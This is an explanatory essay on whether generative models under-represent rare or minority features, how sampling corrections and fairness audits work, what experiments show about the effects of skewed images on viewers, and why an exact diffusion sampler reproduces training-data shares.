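# Under-represented minority features in generative models: the fairness harms, and whether sampling corrections reduce them

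## Rare features, and how a generative model draws its outputs

A generative model is a program that produces new images, text or other data resembling its training examples. In most training sets, a few features are very common and many are rare, and the model's outputs often omit the rare ones, show them infrequently or render them badly. Many researchers consider this a fairness harm when the rare feature marks a social group or a medical condition. Several research groups propose correcting the problem when the trained model draws an output, because this requires no new training. This raises the questions of whether under-representation does harm, and whether such a correction removes the bias or only changes how much of it shows.

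Statisticians call data long-tailed when a few categories are common and many others are each rare. For example, a dataset of 10,000 face photographs might have 7,000 of bareheaded people, 2,000 of people in caps, and 1,000 of people in 200 other kinds of headgear, such as turbans and straw hats, with five photographs of each kind. Each of the 200 kinds makes up 0.05% of the data, so a generator that matched the data exactly would show a turban about once in 2,000 images. Together, the 200 kinds make up a tenth of the data. Someone who asks for 20 images should therefore expect about two with rare headgear, and almost certainly none with a turban. Turbans and straw hats are both minority features here, meaning features that are rare in the training data, but only the turban is likely to mark a social group.

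### Three things called "minority"

*Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) defines minority samples as those in low-density regions of the data, meaning images of low probability. Its examples from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, are eyeglasses and hats, which are rare attribute values. In arguing for generating more such images, the paper remarks that this promotes fairness, because social vulnerability often goes with minority instances. The argument moves from improbable images to rare attribute values, and from those to disadvantaged groups, and neither step always holds.

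An image can be improbable under a model without showing a rare attribute. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that searches for the images to which a model assigns the highest probability. It returned cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons and ordinary samplers never produce such images. On one set of face photographs, the model's probability estimates correlated at 97% with the amount of information in the image, and blurring an image raised its probability. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern among 12,000 generated pictures of everyday objects and animals, where simple images with clean backgrounds had the highest probabilities. So a model may well assign a lower probability to an ordinary face in front of a crowded bookshelf than to a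 man in a turban against a white wall. Um and colleagues instead measure how much an image is damaged when the model reconstructs it from heavy noise. This measure probably tracks rare content more closely, but it still scores individual images and uses no information about groups.

A disadvantaged group is not necessarily rare in the data. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) reports that women make up 56% of the faces in FFHQ, a widely used portrait dataset, but about 25% of a dataset of Wikipedia biographies.

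Rarity also does not reliably predict which features a model handles badly. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, trained face generators with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can retain about any single person, then trained classifiers on the generated faces and tested them on real ones. On FairFace, a dataset labelled by race, gender and age, moderate privacy hurt the rare groups most, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the data and its loss. On CelebA, also under moderate privacy, the classifiers still worked but rarity predicted almost nothing. The relation also disappeared on FairFace under strict privacy, but this is weaker evidence because the classifiers were close to guessing. Ordinary training adds no privacy noise, so the result may not carry over to it.

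The field has no agreed threshold for "rare". In that study, eyeglasses are among the attributes that did badly despite relatively high prevalence, but Um and colleagues list the same attribute of the same dataset as a minority.

### From noise to an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Its developers prepare it by running the process the other way. They take a clean training image x₀ and mix it with noise ε:

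xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The number αₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. When αₜ is 0.99, the picture is slightly grainy. When αₜ is 0.01, the image has a weight of 0.1 in the mixture and the noise has a weight of 0.995, so the result looks like static. A neural network predicts the noise from the mixture and the step number, and training adjusts the network's parameters until the squared error of the prediction is small.

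Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of these images, weighted by probability, which is called the posterior mean. In heavy noise, this average looks much like the average training image, which biases the denoiser toward common features.

The predicted noise also yields the score, which is the direction in which the probability of the noisy image rises fastest (formally, the gradient of the logarithm of its density). Noise leads away from plausible images, so the score points roughly opposite to it: the network's prediction, divided by √(1 − αₜ) and with its sign reversed, estimates the score s. To generate an image, the sampler draws pure noise and then repeats one update:

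xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ + βₜ · s(xₜ)) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · z

Here βₜ is the small amount of noise that step t of the forward process added, and z is fresh noise. The early samplers took about a thousand such steps, and later ones need as few as 20. With an exact score and small enough steps, the outputs follow the training distribution, so a hat that appears in 5% of the training photographs appears in about 5% of the outputs. Um and colleagues correctly describe this sampling as majority-oriented, but a model that matches its training data has to produce rare features rarely. Producing them rarely is a fault only if their shares in the outputs differ from those in the data, or if the data's shares were the wrong ones to copy.

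So far nothing tells the model what to draw. Classifier guidance does this with a second network, trained to recognise a class y in noisy images. The sampler adds that network's gradient to the score:

s(xₜ) + w · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The guidance scale w sets how strongly the sampler pushes toward the class y, and the target distribution becomes proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)ʷ. Suppose two images are equally probable under p(x), and the classifier gives "doctor" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. At w = 1, the sampler should draw the first image 1.5 times as often as the second. At w = 5, it should draw the first about 7.6 times as often (1.5⁵). If the doctors in the two images differ in gender, raising w also changes the share of each gender in the output.

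Classifier-free guidance, which most text-to-image systems use, drops the second network. The developers train one model both with prompts and with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two scores:

s(xₜ, ∅) + w · [s(xₜ, y) − s(xₜ, ∅)]

This notation follows *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where w = 1 means no extra push. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) starts the formula from the prompted score instead, so w = 0 means no extra push and its w is one lower for the same setting.

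A language model generates text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, the sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. Users can change how the sampler picks without changing the model's weights. Suppose the next word after "The engineer said that" is "he" with probability 90% and "she" with 10%. Lowering the temperature setting from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which leaves "she" with 1.2%. A rule that keeps only the most likely words until their probabilities add up to 90% removes "she" altogether.

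### What a sampling correction can reach

A sampling correction is any change to the sampler, its settings or its inputs that is meant to make minority features appear more often without retraining the model. Roos and colleagues sort a diffusion sampler's settings into the strength of guidance, the amount of computation (number of steps and numerical scheme) and the amount of randomness (how much fresh noise enters and when). A correction can also choose the starting noise, rewrite the prompt or select among finished outputs.

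Selection is the simplest method to analyse. *Equalized Generative Treatment* used rejection sampling, which generates images freely and discards those from the over-represented group until the shares match a target. If a feature appears in 5% of outputs, the model must generate about 1,000 images to get the 50 that a balanced set of 100 needs. Rejection sampling cannot balance the set if the model never generates the feature.

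Sampling corrections don't change the model's weights or training data. Some use a guidance classifier, but this is a separate network, and training it doesn't alter the generator. If a model draws turbans badly, a correction that raises their share will produce more bad turbans. *Equalized Generative Treatment* compared generators while controlling their group shares and still found quality gaps between women and men. For face images, the gaps reached 3.2% in precision (roughly the fraction of outputs that look real) and 7.7% in recall (roughly the fraction of real variety that the outputs cover). For language models writing biographies, they reached 25% in precision and 15% in recall.

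### Fair compared with what

The group share is the fraction of outputs for a given prompt that show a given group. To judge it, a researcher needs a target share. Common targets are the group's share of the training data, its share of the population, and an equal split between groups.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 100 images for each of 20 occupations with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. In the newest, SD 3 Medium, 55% of the teachers were women. That is 5 points above an equal split but 19 points below the American workforce, where 74% of elementary teachers are women. Among pilots, 2% were women, which is 48 points below an equal split but only 7 points below the workforce figure of 9%. The model therefore looks fair in both occupations only if we compare teachers with an equal split and pilots with the workforce.

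To tell whether a model distorted a feature's frequency, we need the feature's share of the training data, which is hard to obtain for large web collections. Captions in the data are long and specific while test prompts are short and neutral, so there is no obvious set of training images to count. Roos and colleagues therefore warn that claims of "bias amplification" need a stated baseline, and that a gap between a model's outputs and real-world statistics could reflect either amplification or copying of the training data. Gupta and Brown's "amplification gap" compares outputs with workforce statistics, so it does not establish amplification in the stricter sense of a skew larger than the data's.

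Population figures can also hide large differences between the groups they combine. For the prompt "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used a figure of 46% women, which averages two official categories that are about 29% and 89% female. Their figure of 48% for "scientist" combines physicists, who are about 20% women, with psychologists, who are about 75% women.

Measuring a skew is different from judging it unfair. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies any study that states no ideal or threshold as a study of bias rather than fairness, whatever its title. Who should set the threshold is both a political and a technical question.

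### Counting groups, and miscounting them

Auditors rarely label thousands of images by hand. They draw a batch, run an attribute classifier on it and report the fraction that the classifier assigns to each group. If the true share is p, and the classifier is right with probability q₁ on members of the group and q₀ on everyone else, the expected measured share is

p · q₁ + (1 − p) · (1 − q₀)

If 5% of a model's images show a group, and a classifier is right 95% of the time both for images that show the group and for those that don't, the measured share will be too high. Out of 1,000 images, 50 show the group, and the classifier correctly labels 47.5 of them on average. It also mislabels 5% of the other 950, which adds another 47.5. The measured share is therefore 9.5%, almost double the true share, and half the images counted as showing the group don't show it.

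Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Audits commonly use batches of 100 images. Gupta and Brown use that many per occupation, and *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses that many per prompt. With 100 images, the 95% interval around 9.5% runs from about 4% to 15%, which happens to include the true 5%. With 2,000 images, the interval narrows to between 8.2% and 10.8% and excludes the true value, so the larger sample makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

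If the error rates are known, the formula can run backwards:

p = (measured share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example this gives (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 5%. The adjustment also widens the interval. For 100 images it runs from zero to about 11%, so the audit could not distinguish a group that is absent from one at twice its true share. If a sampling correction doubled the true share to 10%, the measured share would rise from 9.5% to 14%, an increase of less than half. Each side of the comparison would need about 400 images just for the expected difference to equal its margin of error.

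Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, showed that this happens in practice. They had people label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, then compared those labels with the classifiers' counts. For one prompt, the true share of women was 18.6%, and a classifier with 98.7% average accuracy estimated 20.3%. The backward formula corrected the estimate to 18.7%. For a face generator with a true share of 64.2%, a 97%-accurate classifier estimated 61.0% and an 86%-accurate one estimated 53.2%. When errors are about equal across groups, they move every estimate toward 50%, so a skewed generator looks fairer than it is. Teo and colleagues also noted that three published debiasing methods had reported relative improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than 4.98%, the lowest measurement error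 in their tests of face generators.

An accuracy of 95% is realistic for gender but optimistic for many other attributes. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) found that DeepFace, a popular classifier, was right on 95.7% of test images for gender and 88.4% for race. *BiasIG* (2026) tested five general-purpose vision models on 1,000 generated images that ten people had labelled. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% for sex, 71% to 89% for race and 32% to 82% for age, although further training raised the best model above 95% on all three. Some audits do little to check their classifier's accuracy. Gupta and Brown compared DeepFace with one author's judgement on 50 images, and the two agreed on 48, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 86% to above 99%.

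Unequal errors are harder to handle. In *Strike a POSE* (2026), a vision-language model labelled 800 images whose prompts specified a gender. It never chose the opposite gender, but it marked 13% of the women and 1% of the men "unclear". On images from one of the altered generation methods, the figures were 21% and 0.5%. If an auditor dropped the unclear images, a generator that produced equal numbers of women and men would appear to produce 46.8% women before the change and 44.3% after it, even though the true share stayed at 50%.

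That matters for every before-and-after test of a sampling correction, because the correction changes the images and may change the classifier's errors with them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the same backward formula for language models that grade other models' answers. Estimating the grader's error rates once and reusing them to compare two models could reverse the sign of the difference, with a confidence interval that supported the wrong conclusion. The problem gets worse as q₀ + q₁ − 1 shrinks. That quantity is 0.90 in the worked example and fell as low as 0.09 in Fiedler's worst case. Gender audits are therefore much safer, though audits of age or race with a weak classifier may not be. The remedy is to check the classifier on hand-labelled images from both the original and the corrected sampler.

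Even with a perfect classifier, the measured result would still depend on the prompt. Among Teo and colleagues' labelled images, 22.6% of those generated from "one person" showed women, compared with 54.8% for "a person". Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, found that results for text also vary with the prompt. They asked one language model to write about workers of different genders and religions, and checked whether its use of stereotyped keywords exceeded a 5% limit. The model exceeded the limit for every group when asked to continue a story, but for no group when asked to write a personnel memo.

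The classifier labels appearance, since a generated person has no gender identity. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that counts of perceived gender can validly measure discrimination against women, because much of that discrimination is based on perception. The same counts are unfit to measure harm to transgender and nonbinary people, and a two-way label reinforces the gender binary that excludes them. An audit that reports 50% women and 50% men therefore does not test whether the generator ever depicts anyone else.

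## The harm argument and experiments with people

The fairness case for changing how models draw their outputs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Generative models omit minority features, or show them too seldom or badly.
2. The omission harms people.
3. Generating more examples of those features would reduce the harm.
4. Therefore, samplers should generate more of them.

The researchers who build such samplers say little about this argument. Um and colleagues make their fairness remark in one sentence, about adding generated images of rare conditions to the training data of medical diagnosis models. Um and Ye (2024), in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*, repeat the sentence almost word for word and add two citations, one to the earlier paper. Both evaluations mainly measure how unusual and how realistic the images are, which can show that a sampler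 produces rare images but not that anyone benefits from them.

The remark also applies to only one use of the images, as training data for another model. The argument that a text-to-image system should show more female pilots is based on a different kind of harm and needs different evidence.

Audits and training experiments can establish whether models omit minority features, but researchers have to study people, or systems that make decisions about people, to learn whether the omission does harm. They also have to measure the harm with both corrected and uncorrected outputs to learn whether more examples would help. All of this applies only to rare features that mark a disadvantaged group.

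### Two kinds of harm

An allocative harm occurs when a system causes a marginalised group to lose out on something, such as the opportunities, resources and information listed in *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators. Suppose a hospital has few photographs of a rare skin lesion on dark skin and fills the gap in its training data with generated images. If the generator seldom draws the lesion on dark skin, a classifier trained on that data may miss it, delaying treatment for patients with dark skin.

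A representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group, or from its failure to depict the group at all. Suppose a company fills its brochures and slides with generated pictures of managers, nearly all of them White men. Its staff see the pictures every week and come to expect managers to look like that. If that expectation later influences whom they shortlist for a management job, the representational harm has led to an allocative one.

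*The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes harms of representation as slow processes that shape beliefs and attitudes and often lie at the root of harms of allocation. The difference in speed matters for research because an auditor can count missed diagnoses but can't identify when a stereotype took hold.

Published taxonomies classify under-representation differently. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they describe into five types: representational harms, allocative harms, worse service for some users, damage to relations between people, and damage to society at large. The representational harms include erasure, which occurs when people, attributes or objects associated with a group are "systematically absent or under-represented". The risk codebook in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*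 (2026) instead lists under-representation and non-representation as causes of stereotyping. It has a separate entry for systems that perform worse for some groups, which would cover a model that draws turbans badly.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, identify a deeper problem, which is that "harm" sometimes means what a system does and sometimes means the consequences. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", the act is a request, and the effect is that the salt arrives. On their account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts that a system's output performs, and the harm is the effect of entrenching a social hierarchy that gives some groups less power or status. They developed this account for language systems and apply it to one utterance at a time.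 It is hard to apply to omission by an image generator, because a group can be left out of a batch of pictures even though no single picture of a bareheaded man erases anyone.

Corvi and colleagues also hold that the entrenchment happens when the system generates the output, while people's beliefs and feelings may change then or later. If so, a skewed batch does harm before anyone has changed their mind. But no experiment could then refute the second premise, because it would be nearly true by definition, and this view gives no idea of how large the harm is.

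In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) draw on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, for whom justice requires that all adults can deal with one another as peers. On this view, an inaccurate picture of a group is unjust only if it helps to lower the group's standing. Whether it does is partly a question of cause and effect, so experiments can help answer it, although Engelmann and Susser think that public argument has to settle such questions and that no metric can.

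### What skewed outputs do to viewers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) directly tested the effect of skewed AI images. The researchers prompted Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44.3% of such jobs.

The experiment had 100 participants. On each of 100 trials, they saw six faces (White, Asian and Black, with one man and one woman from each group) and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated headshots, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the first task. The share of White men among their picks rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. The share of Asian women fell from 20.2% to 17.1%, which offset more than half of that increase.

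A control group looked at pictures of fractals instead, and its share of White men went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 13. The standardised effect size is d = 0.46, which researchers usually call medium. The interval is wide, but a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the finding.

The control group saw fractals, so the experiment measures the effect of seeing mostly White male managers, not the effect of seeing a larger share of them than in the real workforce. Pictures that matched the workforce might have shifted people's choices too. No group saw a balanced set. Glickman and Sharot also leave open whether the shift lasts.

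A study of ordinary web images provides some evidence on duration. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 423 Americans. People in one group each looked up 22 occupations on Google Images and uploaded a picture for every one. A second group did the same on Google News but uploaded text, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for female to 1 for male.

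The image group's ratings were, on average, 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. The uploaded pictures were more gendered than the uploaded texts by 0.42 on the same scale, so I estimate that about a seventh of the extra skew appeared in people's stated beliefs.

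The participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group showed a stronger bias than the control group, by 0.11 on the test's scale. Three days later, it was still the only group that differed significantly from the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, because psychologists dispute the test's reliability and the difference between the image and text groups was not significant (P = 0.09). However, this is the only one of these experiments that tested for an effect after the session ended. Its pictures came from a search engine, not a generative model.

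Text can also influence people, especially when it takes the form of advice. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 participants in total. The participants looked at photographs of young White men and women and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions, at first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. In two experiments, the researchers picked the recommended traits themselves. In the other two, GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions around traits they supplied.

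Stereotyped advice made participants' choices more stereotyped, and advice that went against the stereotypes reversed their initial bias. In the second experiment, with 191 people, participants' choices were 46% as biased as the advice when it was stereotyped, but only 29% as biased when it was counter-stereotyped. Allan and colleagues conclude that corrections spread less well than stereotypes. However, their measure does not subtract participants' initial bias, which was in the same direction as the stereotyped advice and may explain part of the gap. The researchers also deliberately made the advice extreme and kept it on the screen while people answered, so the experiments show how persuadable people are but provide little evidence about the effect of a typical model's outputs.

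### Whether corrected images help

One team has shown people corrected images and measured the result. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran four preregistered experiments with American participants, who looked at six generated images, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage:

| What the images showed | Skewed set | Corrected set | Participants estimated |
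|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | All White | One person from each of six races | Percentage of the profession who are White |
| Accountants, math scientists or tailors | All men | Half men, half women | Percentage of the profession who are men |
| Middle Eastern men | All bearded | Varied facial hair | Percentage who have beards |
| Middle Eastern women | All with head coverings | Half with head coverings | Percentage who wear head coverings |

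For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any images. Compared with them, people who saw the corrected images gave less stereotyped estimates on all four questions, and people who saw the skewed images gave more stereotyped estimates on all but the question about race in the professions. It made no significant difference whether the researchers said an AI or an artist had made the images. They had chosen sample sizes to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5).

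These results support the third premise, but a less stereotyped estimate is not always more accurate. In the corrected set for the first question, one of the six people was White (17%). White people are a majority of the American population, so a participant who treated the six pictures as representative would have given an estimate that was far too low. Participants also gave their estimates immediately after naming the perceived race of each person, which made race unusually prominent. They may have adjusted a number without changing how they would treat a chef or an accountant.

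The corrected images came from retrained models. For race and gender, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL into 12 versions, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and picked a version at random for each image. Viewers see only the pictures, so a sampling correction should affect them the same way if it produced equally good pictures in the same proportions. But in the experiments on beards and head coverings, the benefit came from more variety within a group, which a correction that changes only group shares would not provide.

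These experiments measured the judgements of viewers in general. None measured the effects on members of a group that is missing or caricatured, and none tested whether the effect on viewers carries over to real decisions such as hiring. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that narrow depictions could lower people's self-esteem and sense of belonging, or discourage them from certain careers, but they did not test this. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) calls for research on these effects.

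### What members of the groups say

The evidence from affected people is more individual testimony than survey figures. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* quotes several people from earlier studies of image search and image classifiers. A woman planning a wedding with her female partner was tired of searching for lesbian weddings and getting "these straight weddings". A participant in the same study said that a lack of representation "promotes the idea that you don't belong". Someone else was frustrated that apps tend to recognise only two genders. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of how people of different gender identities and nationalities experience Stable Diffusion, has a similar complaint as its title.

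These complaints call for different remedies. The woman planning her wedding had stated what she wanted and got something else, so a generator that showed more same-sex couples for "a wedding" would not help her if it still failed on "a lesbian wedding". A correction that balances its outputs with a two-gender classifier would repeat the problem for people who object to such classifiers.

Testimony can show that some people mind and why, but not how many agree or what share for the group they would consider fair. A survey could measure both, but Engelmann and Susser point out that members of a group often disagree about what represents them and who belongs to the group. A developer who averages their answers may produce a portrayal that few of them recognise. Developers who consult a group also usually decide whom to invite, what is open for discussion, and whether the answers change the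 model.

### When more pictures make things worse

A correction can raise a group's share by adding stereotyped pictures of it. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of six races with Stable Diffusion XL and measured how similar the faces were within each race. White faces were the most varied and Middle Eastern faces the least. In a sample the researchers inspected by eye, every Middle Eastern man had a beard. If a sampling correction doubled the share of Middle Eastern men in this model's outputs, the added men would probably have beards too. In the experiment described above, pictures of only bearded men raised people's estimates of how common beards are, so the correction could strengthen a stereotype about the group while making it more visible.

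Developers can respond by aiming for variety within a group as well as a larger share. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on varied portraits from the photo site Flickr, the average similarity between its Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, and between its Latin American faces from 0.54 to 0.39 (identical faces would score 1). A sampler that searches for improbable images within a group might achieve some of this without fine-tuning, but only if the model has already learned the variety. Engelmann and Susser would add that any official target for what a group looks like risks fixing an identity that its members dispute. That is a good reason to prefer a wide range of pictures to a narrow one, but not a reason to avoid adding pictures.

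### When balance misstates the facts

A balanced set of images can also be wrong about the world. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared 100 images per position from each of three generators with the actual leadership of American hospitals. The percentages of men were:

| Position | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
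| Chief executive | 100 | 96 | 68 | 73.2 |
| Chief financial officer | 100 | 84 | 42 | 65.2 |
| Chief medical officer | 100 | 91 | 53 | 85.7 |
| Chief nursing officer | 46 | 7 | 38 | 9.4 |

Across the four positions, 50.3% of Imagen's images showed men. But its share of men was 33 percentage points below the actual share for chief medical officers and 29 points above it for chief nursing officers. Midjourney's images look far more stereotyped, showing mostly men as chief medical officers and mostly women as chief nursing officers, but its share of men was within 6 points of the actual share for both positions.

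The harm argument leaves out a benefit of accuracy. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated the percentage of dots on a screen that were moving right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People who use generated images to learn what a profession looks like could benefit from accuracy in the same way.

Defenders of balanced outputs reply, first, that accurate pictures can also do harm. Engelmann and Susser cite Safiya Noble's 2013 finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. The results roughly matched the American workforce, but arguably reinforced the idea that women belong in the lower-status job. Engelmann and Susser see a case for showing more variety than exists, but grant that this could reduce reliability and trust.

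The other reply is that a single picture makes no claim about proportions. About 14% of chief medical officers are women, so a picture of a woman in that position is accurate. *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* argues that the purpose of the images is what matters. The study found men in 69% of AI-generated images of ophthalmologists, while men make up 73% of the profession in the United States and 71% in Canada. This small gap is an error if the images are meant to document the profession, but it would hardly matter in a recruitment poster. Neither reply helps when the prompt names a specific person or event, as with the historical scenes that Google's Gemini drew with implausibly diverse people in 2024.

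### When synthetic diversity replaces real people

*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) warns of "diversity-washing", in which developers use synthetic data to make a dataset look more diverse than the real data behind it. Its example is an evaluation of facial recognition that used synthetic data. Suppose a company has photographs of 50 women with dark skin and generates 5,000 more. Its test set now looks balanced, but the generated faces vary only as much as the generator has learned to vary them, and it may have been trained on few images of such women. A facial recognition system could therefore score well on the generated faces and still fail on real women with dark skin.

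The paper also raises the issue of consent. To photograph 5,000 women, the company would have to ask them, and some might refuse to help build a facial recognition system or set conditions. Generated faces let the company avoid asking. The paper illustrates this risk with cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, took action over models trained on deceptively collected data. It argues that careless use of synthetic data separates data from the people it represents and concentrates power among those who build the models.

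This objection is weaker when someone only wants more varied illustrations, because those pictures are not used as evidence about anyone. It is strongest when the images are used to train and test other systems, which is the use Um and colleagues had in mind when they mentioned fairness. Even there, it doesn't rule out synthetic images. A rare disease may have too few patients for a large collection of real scans, and those patients could agree to let a generator learn from theirs. Developers could also train a classifier partly on generated images but test it only on real ones, which would show whether it had learned the disease or only the generator's version of it. They would still need enough real patients from the under-represented group for the test.

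## What theory says about learning and sampling rare features

The harm argument depends on generative models omitting minority features or showing them too rarely. Um and colleagues attribute this shortage to a bias in the denoiser, and they used that idea to develop a score for unusual images and a guidance method. But a perfectly trained model has the same bias and still reproduces features in the proportions found in its training data. If a model generates minority features less often than they appear in the data, the cause must be imperfect learning or an imperfect sampler.

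### The denoiser's bias toward common features

A diffusion model gets the posterior mean from the score through Tweedie's formula. For the noising process described earlier, the formula is

E[x₀ | xₜ] = (xₜ + (1 − αₜ) · s(xₜ)) / √αₜ

It becomes simpler if we add noise of variance σ² to a clean value x₀ without shrinking x₀ first. If y is the noisy value, then

E[x₀ | y] = y + σ² · s(y)

So the best guess is the noisy value, moved along the score. The heavier the noise, the further a given score moves it.

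Suppose the "images" in a training set are single numbers, with 95% at −1 (the majority) and 5% at +1 (the minority). After noise of variance 4 is added, one noisy value is +1, the minority's original value. A minority point is 1.65 times as likely as a majority point to produce this value (e^0.5), but majority points are 19 times as common. The odds that it came from the minority are therefore 1.65 to 19, a probability of about 8%, and the posterior mean is 0.08 · 1 + 0.92 · (−1) = −0.84. Tweedie's formula gives the same answer, because the score at this point is −0.46 and 1 + 4 · (−0.46) = −0.84. The posterior mean is positive only when the noisy value exceeds about 5.9, which happens for fewer than 1% of minority points.

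Um and colleagues showed the same effect on CelebA. They added heavy noise to portraits and then denoised them in a single step. Typical portraits kept their pose and gender, but in unusual portraits the denoiser replaced the distinctive attributes with common ones. Um and colleagues regard this as a fairness problem, though they grant that the denoiser's output is statistically the best guess available.

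### Why an exact sampler still matches the data

A sampler moves a small step toward its first guess, adds fresh noise, and guesses again from the new position, so its final output can differ from that first guess. Some paths that start from +1 drift right, where the minority is more probable, and end in the minority. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) derives that, with an exact score, the fraction of paths from a noisy image that end in a class equals the posterior probability of that class. In the example, 8% of the paths from +1 end in the minority, even though the first guess there is −0.84.

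Averaging over all noisy values gives the minority's overall share:

∫ P(minority | y) · p(y) dy = ∫ 0.05 · p(y | minority) dy = 0.05

The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because a probability density integrates to 1.

Suppose we take 10,000 training points, add the noise, and run an exact sampler back from each noisy value. Of the 500 minority points, only about 55 return to +1 and about 445 end at −1. But about 445 of the 9,500 majority points end at +1, so the outputs again contain about 500 minority points. The denoiser's first estimate is positive for only about 6 of the 10,000 noisy values, so judging the sampler by those estimates would lead to the wrong conclusion that it almost never produces the minority.

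In a toy experiment, *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) trained a small diffusion model on 10,000 points in a plane, split between two classes. After balanced training, the score without a class label pointed to the middle of the two classes. After training with a ratio of 99 to 1, it pointed straight at the common class. Tweedie's formula predicts this, because the average of the unbalanced data lies almost on top of the common class, so the direction of the score is not evidence that the model under-produces the rare one. Some class-conditional outputs also drifted away from where balanced training had put them. This drift is better evidence of a learning error, and it is unsurprising when one class has only 100 training points.

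Khilar checked how closely a real network follows the theory. The network was EDM, a diffusion model from Nvidia, and the data was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. He paused the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels, restarted each image 12 times from every level, and counted the classes of the finished images. On average, the counts agreed well with the class probabilities that a separate classifier assigned to the noisy images.

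However, the overall class shares were wrong. With the standard sampler, EDM's shares differed from the data's by about 10% on average, with too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer. The errors were much larger in an older model, DDPM, where frogs made up 19% of the images and dogs and ships about 6% each, instead of 10%. The classes were equally common in the training data, so rarity can't explain these errors, and a skewed output doesn't by itself show that a model under-produces rare features.

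Part of the skew came from the sampler. With the same EDM network and a sampler that adds fresh noise over 256 steps, the average error was 17%. Using 512 steps cut it to 13%, and using 1,024 did not reduce it further. Khilar attributes the remaining error to the network.

### How a network learns the shares

*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to the training loss, which it describes as inherently biased toward common modes (clusters of similar images). The loss is biased in the sense that it averages over training images, so a class with 1% of the images contributes about 1% of it. If the network's error on that class doubles, the total rises by only about 1%, so fixing the error barely lowers the loss. But the loss reaches its minimum only when the network gives the exact posterior mean for every noisy image, and an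 exact posterior mean produces each class in the right proportion. This bias therefore matters only for networks that have not reached the minimum, which includes every network in use.

There is also an older worry that training on scores might miss the shares altogether. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes it for data in two groups that don't overlap. Near the first group, the density of the data is the group's share π times the density p₁ within the group, and

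∇ log (π · p₁) = ∇ log π + ∇ log p₁ = ∇ log p₁

because π is a constant. The score is the same whether the group makes up 5% of the data or 50%, so a network that matched only the scores of clean images could not tell the difference.

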